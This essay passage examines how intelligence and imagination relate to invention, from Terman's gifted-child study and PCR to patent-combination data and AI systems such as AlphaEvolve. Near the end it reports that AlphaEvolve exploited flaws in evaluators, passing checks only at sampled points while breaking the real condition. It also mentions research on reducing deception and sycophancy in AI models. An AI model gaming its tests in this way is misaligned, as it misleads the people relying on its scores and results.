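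A more serious difficulty is that the study changed the lives of the children it followed. Stanley wanted to improve bright children's chances of changing the world, Nature (2016) reports, and he helped them skip grades and take college courses early. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted in a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, objects that 95% of the most able group had some form of accelerated schooling. The acceleration may have contributed to their patents. Isegoria's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth* reports that, among equally able young people, those who had such opportunities later earned more patents. However, more ambitious children may also have been more likely to take those opportunities.

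Hoel's objection weakens any comparison with the general population, which had no such help. It weakens comparisons within the top 1% less, because many of the lower scorers had been through the same talent searches. But the problem remains there, since a child with 700 in mathematics probably impressed more teachers and admissions officers than a child with 500. Some of the apparent benefit of ability at this level therefore likely comes from other people noticing it. Benbow and Lubinski say in Medical Xpress' *Developing our brightest minds* (2007) that more ability is always better "other things being equal", which was seldom the case in their data.

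### The laureates Terman missed

A famous failure of intelligence testing seems to suggest the opposite. In the early 1920s the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman selected 1,528 gifted Californian children, most of them by IQ, and followed them for the rest of their lives. His cut-off was about the top 1%, which Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) put at just below IQ 140. His team also tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and rejected both because their scores were too low. Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor, and Alvarez won it in 1968 for work in particle physics. None of the children Terman accepted ever won a Nobel Prize.

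In 2020, Russell Warne, Ross Larsen and Jonathan Clark simulated Terman's selection. They concluded that he was unlikely to have picked the future laureates, mainly because Nobel prizes are so rare and his cut-off was so high.

A high cut-off has this effect because, on a bell curve, about eight times as many children have IQs between 120 and 135 as have IQs above 135. Even if a child in the higher group were five times as likely to win a Nobel, the lower group would produce about 62% of the two groups' laureates, and the chance that two of those laureates picked at random both came from the lower group would be nearly 40%.

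The accepted children won no Nobels because the prize is so rare. Suppose, generously, that one child in 100,000 grows up to win a Nobel in science, and that half of those winners come from the top 1% by IQ. A group of 1,528 children from the top 1% would then contain 0.76 future winners on average, and would have nearly an even chance of containing none.

Terman's misses show that a single childhood test is a poor way to pick out the greatest inventors, and that someone can do first-rate work with a childhood score below the top 1%. They are not evidence that intelligence stops mattering above some level. Stanley's study, which used a harder test, did better. Its 2,409 participants included a winner of the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, and a winner of the John Bates Clark Medal, the main American prize for economists under 40.

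### Higher scores without a renaissance

Terman and Stanley compared people of the same generation, while James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, compared different generations. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he showed that people in many countries were getting far more questions right than their parents had at the same age. The average score of young Dutch men on a test of pattern puzzles had risen by about 20 IQ points in 30 years.

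If the bell curve of IQ scores moves up by 20 points, the share of people above 150 on the old scale grows about fiftyfold. Flynn argued that such an increase in genius should have caused a cultural renaissance too obvious to miss. He found no sign of one in the Netherlands, where the number of patents granted each year had fallen since the 1960s. He concluded that the tests measured a kind of abstract problem-solving only weakly linked to intelligence.

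If the gains were real gains in intelligence, this would be strong evidence that more intelligence doesn't bring more invention. But the fiftyfold figure assumes that high scorers gained as much as everyone else. Thomas Teasdale and David Owen found in 1989 that the gains among Danish conscripts were mostly among low scorers, while the share of very high scorers had hardly changed. If the Dutch gains followed the same pattern, there were not many new geniuses to produce a renaissance.

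Another reply is that the rise was not mainly in general intelligence. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reported in 2004 that the scores of different generations don't measure quite the same thing, so a man who scores 120 by his grandfather's standards may not reason as well as a man who scored 120 in his grandfather's day. Flynn later attributed much of the rise to modern schooling and work, which train people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. Someone can improve at these skills without becoming much better at designing a machine.

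The Dutch patent figures are also weak evidence. The European Patent Office began taking applications in 1978, so inventors who would once have applied to the Dutch office could apply to it instead. And even a real fiftyfold increase in brilliant people would not have brought fifty times as many laboratories.

Flynn's argument therefore doesn't prove that intelligence doesn't matter for invention. It is a good reason to be cautious about test scores, which can rise much more than the ability they usually indicate. The same could happen if developers train an AI system on problems much like those in the test.

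### Beyond the human range

The evidence gives no good reason to think that intelligence stops helping inventors near the top of the human range, so there is no reason to expect it to stop just above that range. It is much harder to estimate how much a further increase would add.

The average SAT scores of the two quarters of Stanley's sample were 373 points apart, and the patent rate rose from 4.8% in the lower quarter to 13.2% in the upper. If every further 373 points added the same number of percentage points, the rate would reach about 22% and then 30%. If they multiplied the rate by the same factor, it would reach 36% and then almost 100%. The two figures fit both assumptions equally well, and even the first 373-point increase would exceed 1600, the highest possible score on the SAT.

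The share of people with a patent is also the wrong measure to apply to an AI system. About 85% of the top 1 in 10,000 in Stanley's study had no patent by age 38, often because they had gone into work, such as medicine or law, that doesn't produce any. An AI system could be assigned to invent full time, so in this respect the human figures may understate what intelligence can contribute.

They may overstate it in another respect. People differ in intelligence, but they all depend on much the same materials, tools and earlier discoveries, and their experiments take much the same time. A comparison between people can't measure how much these things limit invention, because they limit everyone in the sample. If a new alloy needs a year of corrosion tests, it needs them whether the engineer has an IQ of 130 or 160, so comparing the two engineers' patent records wouldn't show how much the tests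 would slow down a far more intelligent machine.

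## Imagination: how inventors arrive at new ideas

Imagination is the ability to form ideas of things that do not yet exist. It is easier to study as a series of steps. An inventor notices a problem, retrieves knowledge that might bear on it, combines pieces of that knowledge, mentally tests the result, and selects what is worth trying. Inventors go back and forth between these steps. Intelligence tests measure some of the abilities involved much better than others.

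### A night drive in 1983

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to study. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of it in the spring of 1983 while driving to his weekend cabin. He later described his reasoning in Scientific American and in his Nobel lecture.

He started with a different problem, which was how to read a single letter of a person's DNA at a known position. This would help to diagnose diseases such as sickle-cell anaemia, but it was hard because human DNA has about three billion letters, so the signal from any one is tiny. His laboratory could also make short strands of synthetic DNA faster than his colleagues could use them, and he was looking for something to do with the surplus.

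Most of the knowledge Mullis recalled was standard biochemistry. A short strand, called a primer, sticks to the stretch of DNA that matches it. The enzyme DNA polymerase lengthens the primer by copying the strand it is attached to, and heat then separates the copy from the original. A less obvious piece came from his experience writing computer programs with loops, which repeatedly apply the same operation to their own results.

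His first combination used two primers, one for each strand of the DNA, so that he could check one reading against the other. Then he worried that loose DNA building blocks in the sample would spoil both readings. He considered letting the enzyme use them up first, then heating the mixture and starting again. Thinking this through, he realised that each lengthened primer would include the place where the other primer attaches, so the cleaning step would double the DNA he wanted to read. Ten repetitions would give about 1,000 copies, 20 about a million and 30 about a billion.

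Mullis saw that this side effect was more useful than the test he had been designing. He searched for earlier work and asked colleagues, who knew of no reason it should fail, though few were excited. He needed months to get a first result, and other scientists at Cetus did much of the work to make the method reliable on human DNA.

This is Mullis's own recollection, polished by retelling, and it leaves out a predecessor. Kjell Kleppe and colleagues, working in Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory, had published a description of much the same cycle in 1971. Primers were slow to make then, biologists knew few DNA sequences to target with them, and the group took the idea no further. Khorana already had a Nobel Prize, so a lack of intelligence is unlikely to explain why they stopped. Mullis had a pile of unused primers and a reason to think about them, which seems to explain much of why he noticed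 what he did.

### Invention as recombination

Every component of PCR existed before Mullis put them together. Many economists think that nearly all invention works this way, and patent records offer a way to check. The US Patent Office uses about 161,000 codes to label the technologies that make each patent new. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) counted the codes on every US patent from 1790 to 2010. 77% of patents had at least two codes, and about 60% introduced a set of codes that no earlier patent had. Wholly new codes have been rare since about 1870, although the number of patents has kept growing. *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* also concludes, from the same kind of data, that inventors mostly combine existing technologies and only occasionally originate new ones.

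The 60% figure makes invention look more adventurous than it is. If an earlier patent has codes A and B, then a patent with A, B and C counts as a new combination, even if C is a detail. Verhoeven, Bakker and Veugelers used a stricter test in *Measuring technological novelty with patent-based indicators* (2015). They sorted technology into about 8,000 broader groups and looked for inventions that joined two groups for the first time anywhere. Among inventions filed since 1980 that belonged to more than one group, only about 7% did so. They note that almost half of all patents would have passed the test with the finer US codes. The share of inventions that count as new combinations therefore depends on how finely one divides up technology.

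PCR passes the stricter test easily. Its patents belong to eight groups, which make 28 pairs, and eight of those pairs were new. The "oncomouse", a mouse that Harvard geneticists altered to make it prone to cancer, also has 28 pairs, of which four were new. One of the new pairs combined techniques for animal reproduction with genetic engineering. These labels record which technologies an invention combined, but not how the inventor thought of combining them.

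The technologies need not be far apart, either. About half of today's patents with more than one code have all their codes in a single broad class. Youn and colleagues point out that the patent on recombinant DNA, the basic technique of genetic engineering, has 24 codes, 20 of them from one class.

### How unusual combinations fare

Verhoeven and colleagues also counted how many later patents cited each invention in its first seven years. Patents with a new pair received about 9% fewer citations on average than similar patents, but their citation counts varied more. They were also more likely to become extreme hits, meaning their citations were more than five standard deviations above the average for their field and year. About seven in 1,000 inventions that combine technologies become extreme hits, and the researchers estimate that a new pair raises this to about nine. The rare inventions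 that also drew on technical and scientific fields new to their area, as PCR did, had more than double the odds of an extreme hit and received slightly more citations on average.

The lower average citation count is the less certain result. Before the researchers adjusted for field, number of codes and other characteristics, patents with a new pair had received very slightly more citations than the rest. *Technology Familiarity, Recombinant Novelty and Breakthrough Invention*, which covers 26 years of US biotechnology patents, found that new combinations of familiar components raised average usefulness and made failure less likely. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) found that the most cited patents tend to contain the most surprising combinations. The three studies cover different fields and define novelty differently, but all three found that new combinations produce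 more than their share of the big successes.

Like Carlson's copier, some of the best inventions may catch on too slowly to show up in a count of early citations. Veugelers and Pezzoni found that new combinations of similar, familiar components catch on quickly but have little impact, while combinations of science-based components take longer to catch on but have more impact.

*Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* (Kim, Cerigo and colleagues, 2015) found that the patents most likely to be highly cited had mostly conventional pairs of technology codes and one unusual pair. Up to almost 9% of these patents were among the 5% most cited, while patents made up entirely of unusual pairs did worst. The paper measured how unusual each pair was by comparing the number of patents that joined the two codes with the number that chance would predict. For example, if 20 of 41 patents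 have code A and 16 have code B, chance predicts about 7.8 patents with both. If only one patent has both, that is 4.3 standard deviations below expectation, and the pair is very unusual.

The 9% figure is inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the highest success rate, and in one version only 0.1% of patents met them. A simpler split into quarters still showed the same pattern. That pattern also fits PCR, which used ordinary chemistry in an unusual loop.

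### More combinations than anyone can test

If inventions are combinations of technologies, there are too many for an inventor to do without imagination and try them all. With *n* technologies, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 possible triples. The table uses the 161,000 US codes and assumes that ten million researchers, roughly the number in the world, each test one combination a day.

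| Technologies combined | Possible combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 13 billion | 3.5 years |
| Three | 700 trillion | 190,000 years |
| Four | 28 billion billion | 7.7 billion years |

Testing every pair of components is just about manageable, but testing every triple is impractical. A workforce a thousand times as fast would still need 190 years to test the triples and nearly eight million years to test the sets of four. Each extra component multiplies the number of combinations by tens of thousands, which more than cancels a thousandfold gain in testing speed.

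The count is crude. One test per combination is far too few, because two technologies can go together in many ways, but most combinations don't deserve a test at all, such as Youn and colleagues' example of exploding prosthetics. They also show that inventors don't search at random, because about 40% of patents reuse an earlier combination, far more than chance would produce. Good inventors must therefore discard almost all combinations without building them, and most probably never come to mind. This makes simulating and selecting ideas at least as important as producing them, which is what psychologists usually test.

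### Uses for a brick

Examiners can score a divergent thinking test, such as listing uses for a brick, on fluency (the number of answers), flexibility (the number of categories they fall into), elaboration (the amount of detail) and originality. They measure originality either by how rare an answer is among the people tested or by judges' ratings of its creativity.

A person can score high for fluency but low for flexibility. Someone who lists ten things to build, from a wall to a barbecue, scores 10 for fluency but perhaps only 1 for flexibility. Someone who suggests a doorstop, a bed-warmer, red pigment and a weight to save water in a toilet cistern scores 4 for both. Counting rare answers favours people who write a lot, since a longer list is more likely to include something nobody else thought of. It can also reward answers that are rare because they are useless.

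Gerwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. After they corrected for measurement error, the correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. Kim's 2005 meta-analysis of the same question had found 0.17. The correction accounts for the difference, so the link has not become stronger over time.

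The correlation with intelligence depends on how researchers give and score the test. It was about 0.2 when they counted ideas, and above 0.3 when they told people to be creative and scored originality. Gerwig and colleagues suggest that this instruction leads people to reject obvious answers and search more deliberately, which takes reasoning. When researchers presented the test as a game without a time limit, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. Some of the usual correlation may therefore reflect how people respond to exams, such as how hard they try under time pressure.

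Gerwig and colleagues also expected reasoning with unfamiliar material to matter more than vocabulary and general knowledge, but found no reliable difference between the two. That makes sense if people need both knowledge to combine and the reasoning to combine it well.

### Do the tests predict inventors?

The longest follow-up began in the late 1950s, when the American psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave his tests of creative thinking to schoolchildren. In an analysis of their achievements as adults, the tests accounted for just under half of the variance in creative achievement and contributed more than three times as much as IQ. After 50 years, however, the scores correlated moderately with personal achievement, meaning creative activity without public recognition, but not with public achievement.

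The earlier figure comes from a statistical model that corrects for measurement error, which can raise it considerably. The later result is more relevant here because a successful invention is a public achievement. The creativity score did help predict public achievement in combination with intelligence, so the value of one seems to depend on the other. But neither analysis was about inventions, and an ordinary group of schoolchildren contains few future inventors. The follow-up gives little reason to treat a high score on such a test as a sign of a future inventor.

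The tests might predict so little because listing uses for a brick takes no specialist knowledge, whereas Mullis needed to know how polymerase behaves. They also don't usually measure the ability to discard bad ideas and recognise the ones worth pursuing, which *Divergent Thinking and Evaluative Skill* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls evaluative skill. A person could list many uses for a brick without being able to tell which would work.

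### Turning objects in the mind

Spatial ability is closer to the simulation step. Vanderbilt University (2013) defines it as the skill needed to manipulate two- and three-dimensional objects in the mind. In a typical test question, people see a solid shape and choose which of several drawings shows it from another side. An engineer does something similar when working out whether two moving parts will collide.

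In *Creativity and Technical Innovation* (2013), Kell, Lubinski and colleagues followed 563 participants from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth who had taken spatial tests at 13. All were in the top 0.5% by SAT score. More than 30 years later, they recorded who had patents and who had published in any of three groups of academic fields. They then calculated the weighted combination of test scores that best distinguished these outcomes. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance among the outcomes, and spatial ability added 7.6%.

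That is a large addition to the 10.8% from the two SAT scores together. But these percentages measure how well the scores separate people with different outcomes, such as patents and publications in the humanities. They can't be compared with the 0.8% from the Finnish data, which is the share of variance in inventiveness that IQ explained. The exact size of the addition is also uncertain, because the study had 563 participants and relatively few of them held patents.

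According to KQED's *Why we need to value spatial creativity*, roughly 70% of students in the top 1% for spatial talent are not in the top 1% for either mathematical or verbal talent. A university that relies on mathematical and verbal scores to select students will turn away many people who are exceptionally good at picturing how things fit together.

Spatial ability is best seen as a part of intelligence that imagination uses. Spatial questions have one right answer, and psychologists have long included them in intelligence tests. The Finnish army's pattern puzzles partly test the same ability. Kell and colleagues showed that spatial ability adds to mathematical and verbal reasoning, which doesn't establish that imagination is something beyond intelligence. Spatial ability helps an inventor examine a machine that doesn't exist yet, but someone could be excellent at rotating shapes and never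 think of a new one.

### Openness to experience

Openness to experience is a personality trait, measured by questionnaire, that covers curiosity, an interest in art and ideas, and a liking for the unfamiliar. It could plausibly help with retrieval, because someone who reads and experiments outside their own field has a larger store of remote knowledge.

*Creativity in the Advertisement Domain* found a correlation of 0.28 between openness and creative achievement among people who work in advertising. Achievement also correlated with the number of ideas a person produced in a divergent thinking test (0.35), but not with how original those ideas were (−0.01). The study was small, and its participants sell ideas rather than devices, so it is weak evidence about inventors.

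The link may also differ in technical fields. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trait has two parts. Openness in the narrow sense, which is about art, feeling and fantasy, predicted achievement in the arts. The other part, which they call intellect, predicted achievement in the sciences. It consists of an interest in abstract ideas and confidence in handling them. So the part that seems most relevant to invention is also the part closest to intelligence, although openness as a whole correlates with intelligence at only about 0.2 in studies of the general population.

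### Inventors who see nothing

Nikola Tesla wrote that he built his machines in his mind, ran them there and checked them for wear before making a drawing. If invention depended on such mental images, people with aphantasia, who can't form them, should be unable to invent. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* estimates that 2–5% of the population has aphantasia, although *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* found that only 0.7% report no imagery at all on the standard questionnaire.

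The Victorian scientist Francis Galton was the first to study such differences. *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* describes how he asked 100 intellectuals to picture that morning's breakfast table, and some reported seeing nothing. He concluded that scientists as a class have "feeble powers of visual representation". But William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated the survey with modern scientists in 2006 and found very few with weak imagery. They also found that Galton's own published figures didn't support his conclusion.

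More recent evidence partly supports the idea. After researchers named aphantasia in 2015, thousands of people wrote to them. Among those who completed a questionnaire, people without mental imagery were more likely to work in science or mathematics, and people with extremely vivid imagery more often worked in "creative" professions. But the respondents had read about the condition and chosen to write in, so the pattern may partly reflect who reads science news.

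Individual cases show more clearly that people can invent without mental images. Ed Catmull, co-founder of the film studio Pixar, invented some of the basic methods for drawing curved and textured surfaces by computer, yet says he can't picture anything in his mind. The geneticist Craig Venter reports the same.

Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia describe both their memories and their imagined future scenes as less vivid than other people do. Yet they can often solve problems that involve rotating shapes. They probably keep track of how an object's parts relate to one another without picturing the object, and an inventor mostly needs those relations. For example, an inventor can work out whether gears will mesh from their sizes and positions, without picturing their colour.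 Vivid imagery, which is what most people mean by a strong imagination, therefore seems unnecessary for technical invention.

### How separate imagination is from intelligence

How closely intelligence and divergent thinking are related depends heavily on how researchers measure them. If the correlation is 0.25, the two abilities are largely separate, and a person with an IQ of 130 would on average outscore about 69% of people on divergent thinking. But Gerwig and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Emily Frith and colleagues, who combined several tests of each ability. They estimated a correlation of 0.63 between what the intelligence tests had in common and what the divergent thinking tests had in common. With that correlation, the same person would outscore about 90% of people on average.

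Weiss and colleagues gave adults a variety of tests and found a correlation of only 0.27, so the higher estimate shouldn't simply replace the lower one. The true correlation for most such tests is probably nearer the lower estimate. But a low correlation between two tests can mean that one of them is a poor measure, and the long follow-ups suggest that divergent thinking tests poorly measure the imagination inventors use.

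Intelligence and imagination overlap more in some steps of invention than in others. Simulating a device and judging whether it would work are largely reasoning, and spatial tests measure part of that directly. Combining ideas takes reasoning too, as the results for originality suggest. Retrieving knowledge depends more on what a person has learned, and on whether they were curious enough to learn things outside their field. Noticing a problem seems to depend least on intelligence, at least among able people. Khorana's laboratory, for example, had the idea of PCR twelve years early but had no pressing use for it. Better reasoning would therefore probably help inventors work out and judge ideas more than it would help them find the problems and remote knowledge from which those ideas come.

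## Whether AI systems have imagination

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a large share of everything people have published. This gives the models more remote knowledge to draw on than any human inventor has had. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why such models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would keep noticing such connections.

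Published research contains connections that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson saw that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while another linked Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, with unusually thick blood. Nobody had put the two findings together, and a later trial found that fish oil helped some patients.

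The writer Gwern Branwen suggested in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that models miss such links because nothing prompts them to search. A model runs only when given a task, whereas a person's mind wanders between tasks. He proposed a program that would repeatedly pick two concepts at random, ask a model for a link between them, and have a second model discard the dull answers. He expected it to be expensive because most pairs would yield nothing useful.

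### Einstein and the excellent student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, thinks the problem is more fundamental. In his blog post *The Einstein AI Model*, quoted in Fortune (2025), he wrote that an Einstein in a data centre would have to "ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask". He called existing models "yes-men on servers" that seldom challenge an assumption. As Xataka On summarises his view, Wolf rejects the common belief that a genius is an excellent student taken a little further. Students get top marks for answers that the examiner already knows, so he does not expect a system with the abilities of the best students to produce genius.

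He also said that AI's victories at the board game Go were impressive, but that inventing Go would be harder than playing it brilliantly. He compared asking an original question in science to inventing the game.

Later results count against the charge that models only repeat accepted opinion. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical papers that, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came from an internal model. One of them gives a faster way to multiply very large numbers. The best earlier method took about *n* log *n* steps for numbers with *n* binary digits, and experts widely believed that nobody could improve on it. The new method takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a small positive number. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, had not checked most of the details but found the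 result plausible and credited the model with "brilliant ideas". He remarked that most of the other astonishing results in the release were at least expected to be true.

Wolf's point about questions has held up better. How fast one can multiply is an old question, and the model did not choose its problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covers 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model.

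Still, few human inventors would meet Wolf's standard. Carlson was not the first person to want an office copier. Mullis came closer when he saw that a side effect of his diagnostic test was worth more than the test. A system that only answers the question it is given could easily miss that.

### Better than average, worse than the best

Psychologists have given models the divergent thinking tests they give people. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, but the best human answers matched or beat them.

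*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, comparing several models with 100,000 people. The test is to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the list by how rarely the words appear in similar contexts. "Cat, dog, hamster" would score low and "glacier, trombone, mortgage" high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any model, and the top tenth were even further ahead.

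A model could outscore three quarters of all people and still score below the average of the top half, which lies at about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The models in the study are also old by now, and newer ones may well have overtaken the best people.

It would not matter much if they had. A program that picked ten nouns at random from a dictionary should do well on this test, and the researchers could raise GPT-4's score by turning up its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. People find the test hard because one word brings related words to mind, which doesn't affect a program picking words at random. Divergent thinking tests barely predict which people will invent, and there is even less reason to trust them as a measure of invention in machines.

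### Nine Build-a-Breeze Castles

Scoring one list at a time also doesn't show whether people who consult the same model get similar ideas. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people independently chose the same name, Build-a-Breeze Castle. The ideas of people who worked without ChatGPT were all different.

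Switching between models adds little variety to the answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested many models repeatedly on a sample drawn from 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. It measured how similar two answers were in meaning, where a score of 1 is identical. For 79% of the requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, almost all the answers called time either a river or a weaver.

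Part of the cause seems to be that developers train models on human ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that raters prefer text that feels familiar, so training on their ratings pushes a model towards its most typical answer. When the researchers asked a model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, its creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. So the model still has at least some of the missing variety, and a different request can bring it out.

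Sameness is a serious handicap in invention, where one success can make up for many failures. A thousand copies of one model may make far fewer distinct attempts at a problem than a thousand engineers with different backgrounds.

Models may differ more on hard problems than on casual requests. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's proof gives a higher minimum for that number than OpenAI's, so the two systems did not write the same proof. This is only one case, but it suggests that fifty metaphors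 about time are a poor guide to how alike two models' ideas are on difficult problems.

### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared project proposals from an early version of Anthropic's Claude with proposals from 49 researchers who study language models, all on the same seven topics. The model generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were not duplicates. The team then put all the finished proposals into the same style to hide whether a person or the model had written them, and 79 experts reviewed them blind.

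The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers'. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers may not have submitted their best ideas, since most had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it only slightly above the middle of their past ideas.

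A year later, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas, randomly assigning each of them one from either the model or a person. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which experts again reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

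The model in these two studies is long out of date. A more recent comparison, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), gave AI agents at Anthropic the research task of reducing ten faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

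Models surely improved in the year or so between the two studies, but the tasks also differed, so the results don't establish that models went from worse than people to better. In the 2026 study the faults were measurable, so an agent could try a method, count how often the fault still occurred and try another. Si and colleagues' model had to produce a good idea without trying anything. The 2026 result therefore shows that agents are good at finding methods when they can measure success, but it is much weaker evidence that their untested ideas are better than the older model's.

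### AlphaEvolve: propose, test, keep

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how far a model can get when a test is used to select among its outputs. Users first write a program that works, however badly, and mark the parts that may change. They also write an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores any version of the first.

AlphaEvolve then takes an earlier version from its database and sends it to a language model with a few other versions and their scores. The model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator runs the changed program, usually on easy cases first, so that bad versions fail before using much computing time. If the new version works, it goes into the database with its score, and the cycle starts again. The database also keeps some lower-scoring versions that differ from the leaders, because keeping only the best would soon leave the search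 working on near-copies of one program.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a way to multiply two tables of numbers, each with four rows and four columns, using 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and a method that the German mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method using 48 that, like AlphaEvolve's, works for tables of complex numbers and can be applied repeatedly to larger tables. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches for such methods, so the model's contribution was a better way to search.

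Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematics problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The system did worse when the developers made it start from the original program every time instead of building on its earlier versions. Much of its inventiveness therefore comes from accumulating small improvements, which resembles the "cut and try" approach that MacKinnon described in amateur inventors.

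The evaluator has to be right, however. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it exploited flaws in their tests. If a condition was supposed to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points, the system could find an answer that met the condition at those points and broke it in between. AlphaEvolve kept such answers because they scored well, whereas a person trying to solve the problem would have discarded them.

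### A shape too large to find by searching

AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises as an answer improves, and an unfinished proof has no such score. Models have still proved a great deal. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release (21%) where the answer is a counterexample, a single case that breaks a general rule. They also report that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, so the model probably did not simply try every possibility.

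On 24 November 2026 OpenAI followed this with solutions to two problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from the materials it has. The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions, and one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, the standard way to find that corner, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

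In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest walk between two corners of a shape never takes more steps than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that exceeds this limit by about 5%, but a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, remained open. It put the limit at some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions, such as the second or third power.

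OpenAI's model also disproved the weaker claim. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that in 2010 he led an open online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove it. Huiberts adds that specialists disagreed about whether it was true and most would not have bet on either answer, so the model had no accepted opinion to repeat.

Nobody could have found the counterexample by going through shapes one at a time. According to Huiberts, the smallest one has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. No computer could store such a shape, so the disproof had to rest on a general argument about how to build one. The counterexample's size also limits its practical use, and so does the way real simplex programs work. They don't keep strictly to the corners but shift the sides of the shape slightly, which Huiberts and her colleagues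 had already proved makes the method fast.

It is harder to tell whether that argument contains a new idea. Huiberts had not read the proof and believes it because Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted it. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that its ideas are new. In *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose what instructions the model had or how much its researchers steered it, so some of the ideas could have come from the researchers.

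The other solution is a better algorithm for linear programming. Since 1979 mathematicians have had methods that are always reasonably fast, but these may need more steps if the numbers in the problem have more digits. The number of steps the new algorithm needs does not depend on the number of digits. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* had already proved a limit, also independent of the number of digits, on the length of walks that may also cut through the inside of the shape. This is a possible route to such an algorithm, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's model took it.

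### What mathematicians recognise as new

Other proofs are easier to judge, because mathematicians have compared them with earlier attempts. One concerns how many colours it takes to paint an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with only four colours, and OpenAI's model has now ruled out five.

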